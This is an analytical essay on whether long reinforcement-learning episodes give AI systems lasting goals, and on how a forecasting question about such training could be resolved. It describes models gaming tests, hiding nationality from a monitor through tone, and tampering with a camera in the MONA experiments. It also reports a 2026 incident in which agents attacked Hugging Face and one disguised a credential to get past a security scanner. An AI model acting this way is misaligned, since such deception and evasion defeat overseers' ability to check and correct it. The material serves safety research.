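In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) considered what governments should do about AI systems that nobody can test safely. They focus on long-term planning agents, which are designed to compare plans and prefer the one they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen and colleagues argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, whether or not developers used reinforcement learning to build them, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose forbidding developers to build such agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to do so.

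This definition depends on how the finished system plans, so it sets no maximum length for training episodes. A model trained on week-long episodes would qualify if it planned over years. The definition fits the argument about goals, but a regulator would struggle to apply it because much of the planning may happen inside the network. Episode lengths would be easier to check from training records, but a legal limit on them would miss a model whose goals extended beyond its episodes. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These are easier to observe, but they reveal little about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

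### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah agrees that developers could easily train models to deceive them by accident, but he doubts that this would give the models ambitious goals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he assumed that episodes would last a week or a month at most. He argued that the default prediction is then a model that takes every opportunity to get a high score by the end of the episode, and that a model would need a goal with a significantly longer horizon to want to take over the world. Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception generalising from short tasks to long ones. He considers this plausible enough to work on, but he doesn't expect it by default.

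The way training works gives his prediction some support. Suppose a model can score 1 in the current episode, or score 0.9 and leave behind a file that would help it next month. The update depends only on the current score, so it favours the first choice. Over thousands of episodes, this discourages the model from giving up reward now for a benefit after the episode ends.

Training discourages a distant goal only where that goal conflicts with the current score. A model might score well because it expects high scores to get it released, after which it could pursue something else. It would earn the same rewards as a model that cares only about the score, so those rewards wouldn't favour either one. The outcome then depends on which goal a network learns more easily. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a goal without a time limit may be simpler to represent than the same goal with one, and therefore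 easier to learn.

Their evidence for such generalisation is indirect. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often solve longer versions than those they were trained on. Neither result shows a goal extending further into the future.

In the experiments on length described earlier, skills from short tasks carried over only partly to longer ones. But a model might have a long-term goal without the skill to pursue it, and none of the experiments measured how far ahead a model's goals reach, so these results can't settle the disagreement with Shah.

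Shah's reply weakens as episodes get longer. If episodes lasted a year, by the same reasoning a model would seek a high score after a year, and many more ways of gaining influence produce results within a year than within a week. He doesn't name a length at which he would change his mind. Long waits for results give developers a reason to keep episodes short. However, they could reward a forecast of later success, as in the chained election forecasts described earlier, and a model could then learn to care about outcomes well beyond the end of its episode.

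Calendar time may also be a poor measure of how much a model can do in an episode. Thousands of copies of a model working in parallel need not take a year to gain control of a company's computers. A strategy only has to succeed before the episode is scored, and a more capable model can do more in a week. Shah's reply could therefore become less convincing even if developers never lengthened their episodes.

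### Training one step at a time

Shah is also the senior author of a proposal for avoiding the problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with far-sighted feedback. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with later rewards, whereas MONA trains each action only on

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_t, a_t) = r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t),$$

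where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. A step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so for a tool-using model it is usually a turn.

In the 240-turn coding episode, the overseer might approve of opening a file at turn 12 because it looks relevant. The test result at turn 240 would not affect how the model is trained on turn 12. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer recognises in advance. It gains nothing from setting up a trick at turn 12 that deceives the grader at turn 240.

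Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same feedback for both methods. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set whose answers were all the same, and then code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The pattern held across ten training runs per method.

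In the second experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became more accurate than was possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor rarely detected the hidden information. With MONA, changing the stated nationality made almost no difference to the model's accuracy.

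The third experiment varied the horizon directly. In a simple grid game, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. The agent could get both blocks into the hole and score twice by first pushing one of them in front of the camera. An agent trained to look only one step ahead, with good guidance from the overseer, pushed in one block as intended. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, agents became more likely to block the camera.

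These experiments show that rewarding the results of later steps can reinforce deception and tampering, and that a shorter horizon can prevent it. They don't show that the resulting habits become lasting goals. The language models took only two steps per episode, and the researchers examined their behaviour only on the training tasks.

### What MONA costs

MONA makes it very hard for a model to learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and understood its brilliance only after the game, so an overseer would have had no reason to approve of it. The researchers expect MONA to lower measured reward almost by definition. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think closer monitoring is a better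 first step.

MONA would lower performance on real long tasks by an unknown amount, and it would need a great deal of oversight. With 16 rollouts of 240 turns each, an overseer would have to judge 3,840 turns for a single coding task. But feedback would arrive after every turn, which would avoid much of the difficulty of dividing credit for a late result among earlier turns.

When the overseer's judgement is poor, an agent with a one-step horizon may be unable to complete the task. In the grid game, agents with noisier guidance needed a longer horizon to do well, but the researchers could often still find one that did not lead to tampering. Developers might therefore choose a horizon of several steps, accepting a higher risk of gaming for better performance.

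The overseer also has to judge actions without seeing their results. When the researchers instead based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. MONA therefore can't be combined with some of the process rewards described earlier, such as those that score a step by letting the model continue from it and checking the answer.

MONA leaves other problems unsolved. A model can still cheat within one step, for example by hard-coding the expected test answers. It can also mislead the overseer about the step it is taking, or pursue a goal it picked up elsewhere in training.

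### Two observations from 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The agents had already worked out how to generate the test answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained the wrong way. METR concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. This resembles the behaviour Shah predicted, since the agents went to great lengths to score well on the task at hand.

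Some of the agents' behavior fits his prediction less well. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which makes little sense for an agent that cares only about its own score. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal account by one of the investigators, adds that some of the agents' projects continued after individual agents had finished. She lists the time span of misaligned goals among the things that were more worrying than in earlier incidents. But the agents may have imitated human teamwork, or learned to cooperate by training alongside other agents.

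The incident can't show whether long training episodes caused any of this. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how long the episodes were, and METR didn't investigate the earlier incidents during training. Nobody has compared these agents with otherwise identical ones trained on shorter episodes.

OpenAI's July account compares its long-running model with earlier, less persistent ones. But the new model was probably more capable in general, and the account doesn't separate the effect of that from the effect of longer training. Persistence on one task also isn't evidence of a goal that lasts beyond that task.

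Forgotten instructions, which OpenAI also reported, may explain some failures on long tasks, but they can't explain all of them. When a security scanner blocked a login credential, the long-running model disguised the credential and wrote that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with different episode lengths, then see which copies give up reward during the episode for an advantage after it. Developers could run this experiment, but outsiders would need much more access than they usually get. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

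## The forecasting question about leading systems

If long training episodes could give a system lasting goals, it matters whether developers train their strongest systems this way. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events, published a question about this in August 2024. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) lists it as ZZ27a in an appendix of 75 questions about AI risk.

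### From an interview to two criteria

The institute was looking for near-term events that would change people's estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In each interview, which lasted about an hour, the interviewee first estimated the risk of extinction, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a certain year and would shift that estimate a lot. The researchers looked for signs of higher risk in most interviews and signs of lower risk in a few.

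One expert suggested that reinforcement learning over long time horizons would be very effective, and that developers would use it to train the leading AI systems. The expert meant a method that can learn well even if feedback comes only after long intervals. The appendix doesn't give the expert's reasons, or the probability of extinction they would assign if this happened.

Staff at the institute then turned the suggestion into a question that someone could settle. They wrote two criteria, and meeting either one by 2030 is enough for a "yes".

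- **The HELM route.** In 2030, the publicly deployed language model that performs best on HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, is one whose developer used "long horizon" reinforcement learning on tasks of at least 100 timesteps.
- **The panel route.** A panel of experts agrees that developers trained at least three of the five most "significant" AI systems created between 2025 and 2030 with what people in 2022 would have considered long time horizon reinforcement learning. The panel also decides which systems are significant, judging by revenue, for example, or by capabilities.

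### What the criteria leave out

Neither criterion requires the training to be "very effective" or the system to "learn well" from late feedback. Suppose a developer adds a few hundred 150-turn episodes at the end of training, sees no improvement and releases the model anyway. If that model leads HELM, the answer could be "yes", although the expert's claim would be false. The staff may have dropped these words on purpose, since their aims included making questions easy to settle and removing conditions that made either answer too likely.

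The HELM route also measures the length of the task, not the delay before the reward. Repairing the file with 240 small bugs takes 240 turns, which is long enough, even though a test follows each repair. The question doesn't define "long horizon", although one could argue that the phrase shouldn't cover such training.

The dates also conflict, since the appendix gives 2027 as the year for settling ZZ27a, while the criteria refer to 2030. The letters in the codes appear to identify the interviewee, and the same letters appear on questions for 2027, 2032 and 2037, so this expert probably chose those years. The interviewers started with 2030, 2050 and 2070, but began letting people choose their own years when these proved too late for those who expected rapid progress.

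The staff may have moved the deadline back to one of the original years when they wrote the criteria. Another question from the same expert, about AI's influence on people's decisions, has 2037 in its code and 2050 in its criteria. If so, they did this inconsistently, since the expert's question on interpretability kept its 2027 deadline. For ZZ27a, the end of 2030 is the only deadline that works for both routes, because nobody can identify the leading model "in 2030" before that year begins.

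ZZ27a doesn't state the panel's size, selection method or voting rule. If six of ten experts say "yes", the panel "agrees" under majority rule but not if the rule is unanimity. Other questions in the same appendix specify a threshold. One on engineered viruses requires at least 60% of a panel to agree that an extinction-level pathogen is feasible, and another on an AI arms race specifies a 50% majority.

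### Counting to 100

In most reinforcement learning, a timestep is one round in which the system observes its environment and acts. For a language model, a timestep could be a token or a turn, and whether a task reaches 100 timesteps often depends on which is counted.

| Training task | Counted in tokens | Counted in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Coding episode | 180,000: long enough | 240: long enough |
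| Same repair by a more efficient model | 45,000, at 750 per turn: long enough | 60: too short |
| Average episode in the software set-up from Zhang's survey | About 131,000: long enough | About 64: too short |
| Maths answer | 12,000: long enough | 1: too short |
| Chat reply of 150 words | About 200: long enough | 1: too short |

If a timestep is a token, the threshold excludes almost nothing. A hundred tokens is roughly 75 English words, so even the preference training that OpenAI described for InstructGPT in early 2022 would often meet it. The staff probably didn't want a threshold that ordinary chatbot training had already met. They may have relied on the words "long horizon" to exclude such cases, but then the number adds very little.

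Counting turns fits the expert's suggestion better but makes the threshold quite demanding. Much published agent research would not reach it, since ALFWorld and WebShop episodes end well before 100 turns. Oddly, a developer's training could also stop meeting the criterion because its model had learned to do the same repair in fewer turns, as the efficient model in the table does.

The wording doesn't specify how many of the tasks must be this long. In the set-up with an average of 64 turns, some episodes probably run past 100. A generous reader could accept any training that includes such episodes, while a strict reader might require most episodes to be that long.

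### How informative the question would be

An unclear threshold can make a question less useful as well as harder to settle. McCaslin and colleagues rate a question by how much its answer is expected to change someone's estimate of the risk. If $c$ stands for "yes" and $U$ for extinction, the value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c),\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c),\, P(U)\big),$$

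where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability $q$ is from an old one $p$:

$$D(q, p) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

They then divide by the highest possible value, which is what the person would gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen.

A hypothetical forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely. A "yes" would raise the estimate to 15%, and a "no" would lower it to 5%, so the question scores about 4.5% of the maximum. If the forecaster then learns that a timestep means a token and becomes 99% sure of a "yes", a "no" would still lower the estimate to 5%, but a "yes" would raise it only to about 10.05%. The score would fall to 0.05% of the maximum, roughly a ninetieth of what it was.

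For comparison, when the superforecasters rated questions at length, the highest average score was 6.34%, for a question about AI causing more than a million deaths with an inadequate response. The best of the popular questions that the researchers took from forecasting websites scored 0.28%.

The report contains no such score for ZZ27a, which was not in the main survey. Eight superforecasters first gave quick ratings, spending about a minute on each question. Five people who knew the views of concerned experts also picked the questions they thought those experts would find most informative. Eleven of the interview questions then went into the main survey, and the researchers later added two more. They asked participants to spend about 20 minutes on each question. The appendices compare quick and slow ratings only for questions that reached the main survey, so any quick ratings of ZZ27a would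 be in the separate data file for the filtering round.

The question's absence from the main survey is weak evidence that it was uninformative. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a superforecaster's quick and slow ratings was 0.03. All the superforecasters with quick ratings on record gave a question about deep learning revenue a score of zero, yet it ranked second among the 2030 questions in their main survey. As a check, the researchers also included a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, chosen at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. The experts in the main survey ranked it second for 2030.

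This project also has no public forecast for ZZ27a. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the forecasting website Metaculus, includes the extinction question and four of the study's indicators, but not this one, so no website is due to resolve it in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute mentions a follow-up when questions start to resolve that year, but only as possible further research.

### HELM after June 2026

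The HELM route depends on a benchmark that may no longer be able to identify a leading model in 2030. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes HELM as the centre's open-source software for testing models in a standard, reproducible way. The centre used it to publish rankings of models.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and the centre will add no new evaluations to the rankings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later, so under this policy the rankings will not include Astra or any later model. By 2030, the most recent results will be more than three years old.

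Someone settling the question could take the top model from the old rankings if it was still publicly deployed, but few people would call it a leading system by then. Running HELM on the models of 2030 would be closer to what the staff intended. The code is still available, although Stanford CRFM warns that many tests and models rely on outside services and may stop working. Independent testers might also choose different settings and rank different models first.

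"Performs best on HELM" could mean several things even while the centre was still adding results. The original version scored models on seven kinds of measure, including accuracy, fairness and efficiency, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. The centre later published separate rankings for particular purposes, such as Arabic and long documents, and a model could lead one and do badly on another.

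The Arabic ranking shows how much the rules can matter. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) switched off "thinking" (extended reasoning before an answer) where possible and left out models that always do it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, so a rule like this can exclude some of the systems ZZ27a is about. The top model was LLM-X from Arabic.AI, which helped produce the ranking. LLM-X may well have been the best at those Arabic tests, but that doesn't make it one of the world's leading AI systems.

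These problems make the panel route the more practical of the two. It doesn't depend on HELM or the 100 timesteps, but the panel has to work out what people meant by "long" in 2022.

### What counted as long in 2022

The best-known examples at the time came from video games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019, played matches of about 45 minutes. The game ran at 30 frames a second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so it passed 100 timesteps in about 13 seconds and took about 20,000 actions in a match. OpenAI named long time horizons as one of the project's main difficulties, and contrasted Dota 2 with chess, which lasts about 80 moves, and Go, which lasts about 150.

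But OpenAI Five received feedback throughout each match, with frequent small rewards for things like earning gold and gaining experience in addition to a larger one for winning. In 2018, OpenAI described raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997 per action, which lengthened the time for a reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Even at the higher value, a victory 20,000 actions away has only about 0.25% of its full weight at the start of the match. OpenAI Five therefore learned its early moves mostly from rewards that came well before the end.

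AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is closer to the expert's description. Its matches took thousands of actions, and its main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given at the end without discounting. Learning first by imitating human matches helped it handle the long delay, as did the rewards it could earn in later training for following strategies taken from human play.

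Preference training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models in 2022, is the clearest example of training that was not long-horizon. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit, so each episode had only one step. The algorithm adjusted the probabilities of individual tokens, so each token could also have been counted as a step. But an expert who considered preference training long-horizon on that basis would have had no reason to suggest long-horizon training as a future development.

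| Training | Length of an episode | When rewards came |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | About 20,000 actions, 45 minutes | Throughout the match, and for winning |
| AlphaStar | Thousands of actions | Mainly at the end |
| InstructGPT | One reply | After the reply |
| Coding episode, for comparison | 240 turns, three hours | Once, at the end |
| Maths answer, for comparison | One reply of 12,000 tokens, about four minutes | Once, at the end |

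The coding episode is closer in number of actions to a game of Go than to a match of Dota 2. But it takes four times as long as the match, and its only reward comes at the end, so it fits the expert's phrase about "long intervals" better than OpenAI Five does. It would be strange to count OpenAI Five as long-horizon and exclude this episode. The maths answer has the same structure as InstructGPT's training, with one reply and one score. The case for counting it as long-horizon is that it contains far more reasoning than a typical chat reply in 2022, and the result depends on choices made thousands of tokens earlier.

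People concerned with AI risk used a much stricter standard. In her 2020 forecasting framework, Cotra used "long horizon" for effective horizons of about a million to a billion subjective seconds, or 12 days to 32 years of experience at roughly human speed. Her medium range ran from about 17 minutes to 12 days. The coding episode would take a skilled programmer a working day, so it would probably count as medium.

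Many of the experts that McCaslin and colleagues interviewed worked on AI risk, and some of the study's other questions refer to Cotra's framework by name. The expert behind ZZ27a may therefore have been thinking of training on tasks that take weeks or months. But the panel has to apply the general usage of 2022, and a games researcher at the time could reasonably have called a 45-minute match long.

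## How a panel could reach a verdict

After agreeing on what "long" meant in 2022, the panel would have to pick five systems and find out how their developers trained them. ZZ27a leaves the panel's membership and voting rule open, but another question from McCaslin and colleagues specifies both, along with how sure the panel must be, and could serve as a model. The answer to that question can depend on whether a US president believes in popular conspiracy theories. For that condition to be met, a panel from the National Academy of Sciences must decide by majority vote that the president "probably" or "definitely" believes in them.

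Forecasters have also proposed standing panels, which they call resolution councils, for AI questions that no statistic or public record can settle. A council might have at least five members with technical training, from different organisations and branches of AI. Members would promise to reach a verdict by a set date, decide by majority vote and add each ruling to a public collection for use in later cases.

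### A six-step procedure

A panel for ZZ27a could adapt this idea as follows. The steps are a proposal, and nobody has tried them on this question.

1. Fix the definition. Members write down what counts as a step, how long an episode must be, when the reward must arrive and how much of the training such episodes must make up.
2. Choose the five systems, before looking at how anyone trained them.
3. Gather evidence. Members collect public documents and send every developer the same written questions.
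4. Grade the evidence by how directly it bears on the definition and on the exact version of the system.
5. Vote on each system separately, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the options.
6. Publish the votes, the reasons and the remaining doubts.

The order matters because members who already know the evidence could choose a definition, or a list of systems, that gives the answer they expect. The panel could test a draft definition on well-known cases such as OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and InstructGPT. If it excludes AlphaStar or includes InstructGPT, it probably doesn't match how people used the term in 2022. The definition should also concern training. Cohen and colleagues' definition of long-term planning agents depends on how the finished system plans, so it would answer a different question.

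Choosing the systems is hard. The criterion covers "AI systems", not just language models, so a panel that judged significance by revenue might include the software that selects advertisements on a social network. A panel that judged it by capability might choose several versions of one company's model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than three months apart, and counting them separately would give OpenAI's training methods two of the five places. Allowing one system per developer would avoid this, but the panel would sometimes have to pass over a more significant system for a less significant one.

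The people who know most about a developer's training usually work for that developer. They have a stake in the verdict, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from explaining their votes. They could give evidence and leave the voting to others.

Members could vote privately, read one another's anonymous reasons and then vote again. This borrows from the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own. It makes members less likely to follow whoever speaks first or most confidently.

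The panel also has to decide whether to vote on each system or on the question as a whole, because the two methods can give opposite results. Suppose three panellists judge five systems, A to E.

| Panellist | A | B | C | D | E | Number of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Panellist 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Panellist 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
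| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |

Systems A, B and C all pass if the panel votes on each system separately, so the answer is "yes". If the panellists voted on the whole question instead, they would unanimously answer "no", because each thinks that only two systems qualify. ZZ27a's wording fits separate votes better, because the panel has to agree about "at least 3 of the 5".

The panel also needs a rule for "unknown" votes. The experts have to agree that developers trained the systems in this way, so a system whose training is unknown presumably doesn't count towards the three. The answer would then be "no" if every developer stayed silent, even if all five had trained on episodes lasting weeks. The panel could instead declare the question void or give a probability, but forecasters would need to know this in advance. Whatever the rule, the published verdict should separate "no"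 from "unknown", because someone worried about long-term goals would be reassured by five clear cases of short training but not by five silent developers.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence would come from an outside evaluator who had read the records of the final training run. Those records would show how long the episodes were, what share of the training they made up, and when the program calculated the reward. Evaluators more often get to run the finished model, which shows what it can do. Even an evaluator with full access might be able to give the panel only a short summary, and only with the developer's consent.

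A technical report that gives the settings of the final run comes next, especially if the developer also publishes the environments and code. A panel can check such claims without relying on anyone's summary. It still has to confirm that the settings belong to the right model, which is difficult for the published GLM-5.2 token limit.

The panel could learn almost as much by asking each developer a few precise questions. For example, it could ask whether training included episodes of more than 100 turns with most of the reward at the end, and whether those episodes produced at least a tenth of all the tokens generated in reinforcement learning. A developer could answer "yes" or "no" without revealing its tasks or algorithms. The answers would be more reliable if a named executive signed them, because a false statement could then damage that person's reputation.

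Documents that developers prepare for regulators are of limited use. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it document how they trained each model, including the main stages, the methods and what the model is "designed to optimise for". The recommended length is only 400 words, with another 200 to explain the company's main design choices.

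A description of that length has room for the distribution of episode lengths, but the form has no field for it. The form's example describes a model trained first to predict the next word and then on human preferences. It gives the number of passes through the data in each stage, but not how long an episode lasts or when a reward arrives. A developer could write a similar description of a model trained on 240-turn software repairs, and the panel would not learn that the episodes were that long.

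The panel would probably never see the form. This part of it is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who receive it only on request. They must give a legal basis and a purpose, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and keep the answers confidential. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information, but it requires them to keep the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. The records for a model released in 2026 should therefore still exist when a panel meets in 2030, and the panel could ask the company to release them.

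The European Commission says a separate chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation described above unless their models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Some of those developers publish more about their training than the form would require.

American state laws are unlikely to provide the missing information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly concern how developers of the largest models manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to publish the length of their training episodes.

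System cards are public and usually name the model, but they tend to describe training in general terms. Staff remarks can be more specific, but a panel should use the original recording or transcript and check which system the speaker meant. Shah's "week or a month" would receive a low grade because he was making a prediction and named no system. It would be much stronger evidence if he told the panel in writing how long the longest episodes were for one version of Gemini.

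Purchases of training environments show only that a developer could have trained on certain tasks. A purchase is more informative if the panel can inspect the environment and look up its turn limit, although the buyer may have changed that limit. Most contracts are private, so the panel would usually have to rely on suppliers and news reports.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it could establish | Could a panel see it? |
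|---|---|---|
| Training records read by an outside evaluator | Episode lengths, timing of rewards and share of training | A summary at most, if the developer agrees |
| Technical report with settings or code | The same, if it covers the final run | Yes, mostly for open-weight models |
| Signed answers to the panel's questions | Whether training met the panel's definition | Yes, if the developer replies |
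| Documentation for regulators | The main stages and aims of training | Not unless the developer releases it |
| System card | Usually whether the developer used reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Remarks by named staff | Anything from a precise figure to a vague impression | Yes |
| Purchases of training environments | That the developer had access to suitable tasks | Sometimes |
| Abilities of the finished system | Very little about its training | Yes |

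The panel could turn this ranking into a rule. A statement is direct if it is about the exact model version and explicitly answers the point in the definition, and partial if it is about that version but only implies the answer. Everything else is indirect, including evidence about earlier models. A "yes" might require one direct statement or two independent partial ones. Two news articles based on the same interview would count as one statement.

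### Why ability is weak evidence

By 2030 a panel will probably have plenty of evidence that leading systems can work on long tasks, and little about how developers trained them. It might be tempting to infer one from the other. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a reason to be careful. They start from the same simplification as the earlier example of rare successes, in which one wrong step ruins the whole task. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the task length at which it succeeds with probability $s$ is

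$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The table gives this length for a success rate of 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | about 69 |
| 99.5% | about 138 |
| 99.9% | about 693 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a system can finish, although a test of single steps would barely show the improvement. A developer could get this improvement from better pretraining, a larger model or more practice on short problems. So in this simple model, a system can become able to finish far longer tasks without training on one.

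Sinha and colleagues also tested how long models could stay accurate on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. All but the two smallest models in the main test got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. Larger models stayed correct for more turns, even though every model was given all the information it needed.

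The models became less accurate as they went on, so a constant $p$ is too simple. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, which suggests that a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Larger models were just as susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

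A panel could explain such steadiness over 100 turns without assuming training on long episodes. Reinforcement learning may have helped, since it rewards getting the answer right rather than continuing the text in the same vein. But the software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the record, which may have made them less dependent on previous turns. For models that didn't reason first, removing the earlier history also reduced the problem, without any further training.

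They also measured how many additions a model could do within one turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four without writing out its reasoning, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on single replies to questions with checkable answers. A model trained largely on one-turn episodes can therefore carry out more than 100 steps, though some of R1's advantage over V3 comes from writing out its reasoning.

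These are models from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than repairing software. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The single-turn test also doesn't strictly require sequential steps, because a model could in principle add many of the numbers in parallel. The results still show why a panel can't infer the length of training episodes from a measure of ability.

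Scaffolds, the software that runs a model and manages its tools, weaken the inference further. Suppose a model gets each of 240 steps right with probability 0.99, so that it completes the whole task 9% of the time. Then suppose a scaffold checks the work after every 20 steps and, if it finds an error, restores the last good version and lets the model try again, for up to three attempts in total. The model gets a stretch of 20 steps right 82% of the time on a single attempt and 99.4% of the time within three. It therefore completes all 12 stretches 93% of the time, with no change in its training. Real checks miss some errors, so the gain would usually be smaller.

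Earlier experiments showed that skills from short tasks also carry over to longer ones to some extent, so a model may succeed on long tasks without having been trained on them. Nobody knows how far this goes in the largest models. Failure on long tasks doesn't prove that a developer never trained on them either, because in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, training on 16-step problems with only an outcome reward hardly improved the model.

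A panel can still give ability some weight. Suppose its members think that 90% of systems trained on long episodes could finish a day-long software task, but that 60% of other leading systems could too. If they start with a 50% chance that a given system had such training, seeing it finish the task raises that chance to only 60%. A statement in a technical report that the system had such training would be much stronger evidence. If the members expected to find such a statement for 50% of the systems with the training and 1% of the others, finding one would raise the chance from 50% to 98%.

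### A dry run on five systems

The procedure can be tried on five systems that might have made the list in late 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This selection is limited to one system per developer, and a real panel might well replace some of them. Three definitions cover most of the range members might consider.

- The token reading requires reinforcement learning on episodes of at least 100 tokens.
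- The turn reading requires episodes of at least 100 turns, with the reward mainly at the end.
- The days reading requires feedback that arrives days after the actions it depends on, and such episodes must form a main part of training.

| System | Token reading | Turn reading | Days reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, probably no |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes, by inference | Unknown | Unknown, probably no |
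| Gemini 4 Carbon | Yes, by inference | Unknown | Unknown, probably no |
| Muse Wonder | Yes, by inference | Unknown | Unknown, probably no |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | Unknown | Unknown, probably no |
| Answer under the 3-of-5 rule | Yes | No, if "unknown" doesn't count | No |

The token reading is easy to satisfy. OpenAI and DeepSeek have disclosed enough to show that their two systems meet it. For the other three, the panel would have to infer the answer. Sinha and colleagues tested earlier Claude and Gemini models in a group of reasoning models, and link that group's performance to reinforcement learning. For Muse Wonder, the panel would have to rely on general practice, since even ordinary preference training would often be enough.

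Under the turn reading, the evidence is insufficient for a verdict because the signs of tool use in OpenAI's and DeepSeek's training don't show whether any episode reached 100 turns. A real panel would also go through each developer's technical documents and ask for missing figures, which could resolve some of these unknowns.

A panel has some grounds to doubt the days reading. Long episodes allow few updates, and developers now release new versions within months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had done all the reinforcement learning for the new version in that time, with three-day episodes and a maximum lag of eight updates, it could have made about 200 updates. Training with so few updates is possible, and OpenAI may have started earlier. But a developer in a hurry has good reason to use shorter episodes for most of the training.

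The verdict depends on the definition, changing from "yes" for 100 tokens to "no" for feedback delayed by days. It can also depend on how much evidence the panel requires. If a "yes" needs direct evidence or two partial statements, only Astra and DeepSeek's model would pass under the token definition, and two out of five isn't enough. If the panel only had to find that the developers "probably" used such training, as in the question about the president, all five would pass.

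The standard of proof matters most under the turn reading. Members could conclude that at least three of the five developers had probably trained on 100-turn episodes, reasoning that developers now build software tasks in bulk, that one published set-up averages about 64 turns and that some episodes must run well past that average. Members who insisted on a published figure would have to vote "unknown" every time. If such episodes also had to make up a substantial share of training, even "probably" would be harder to justify.

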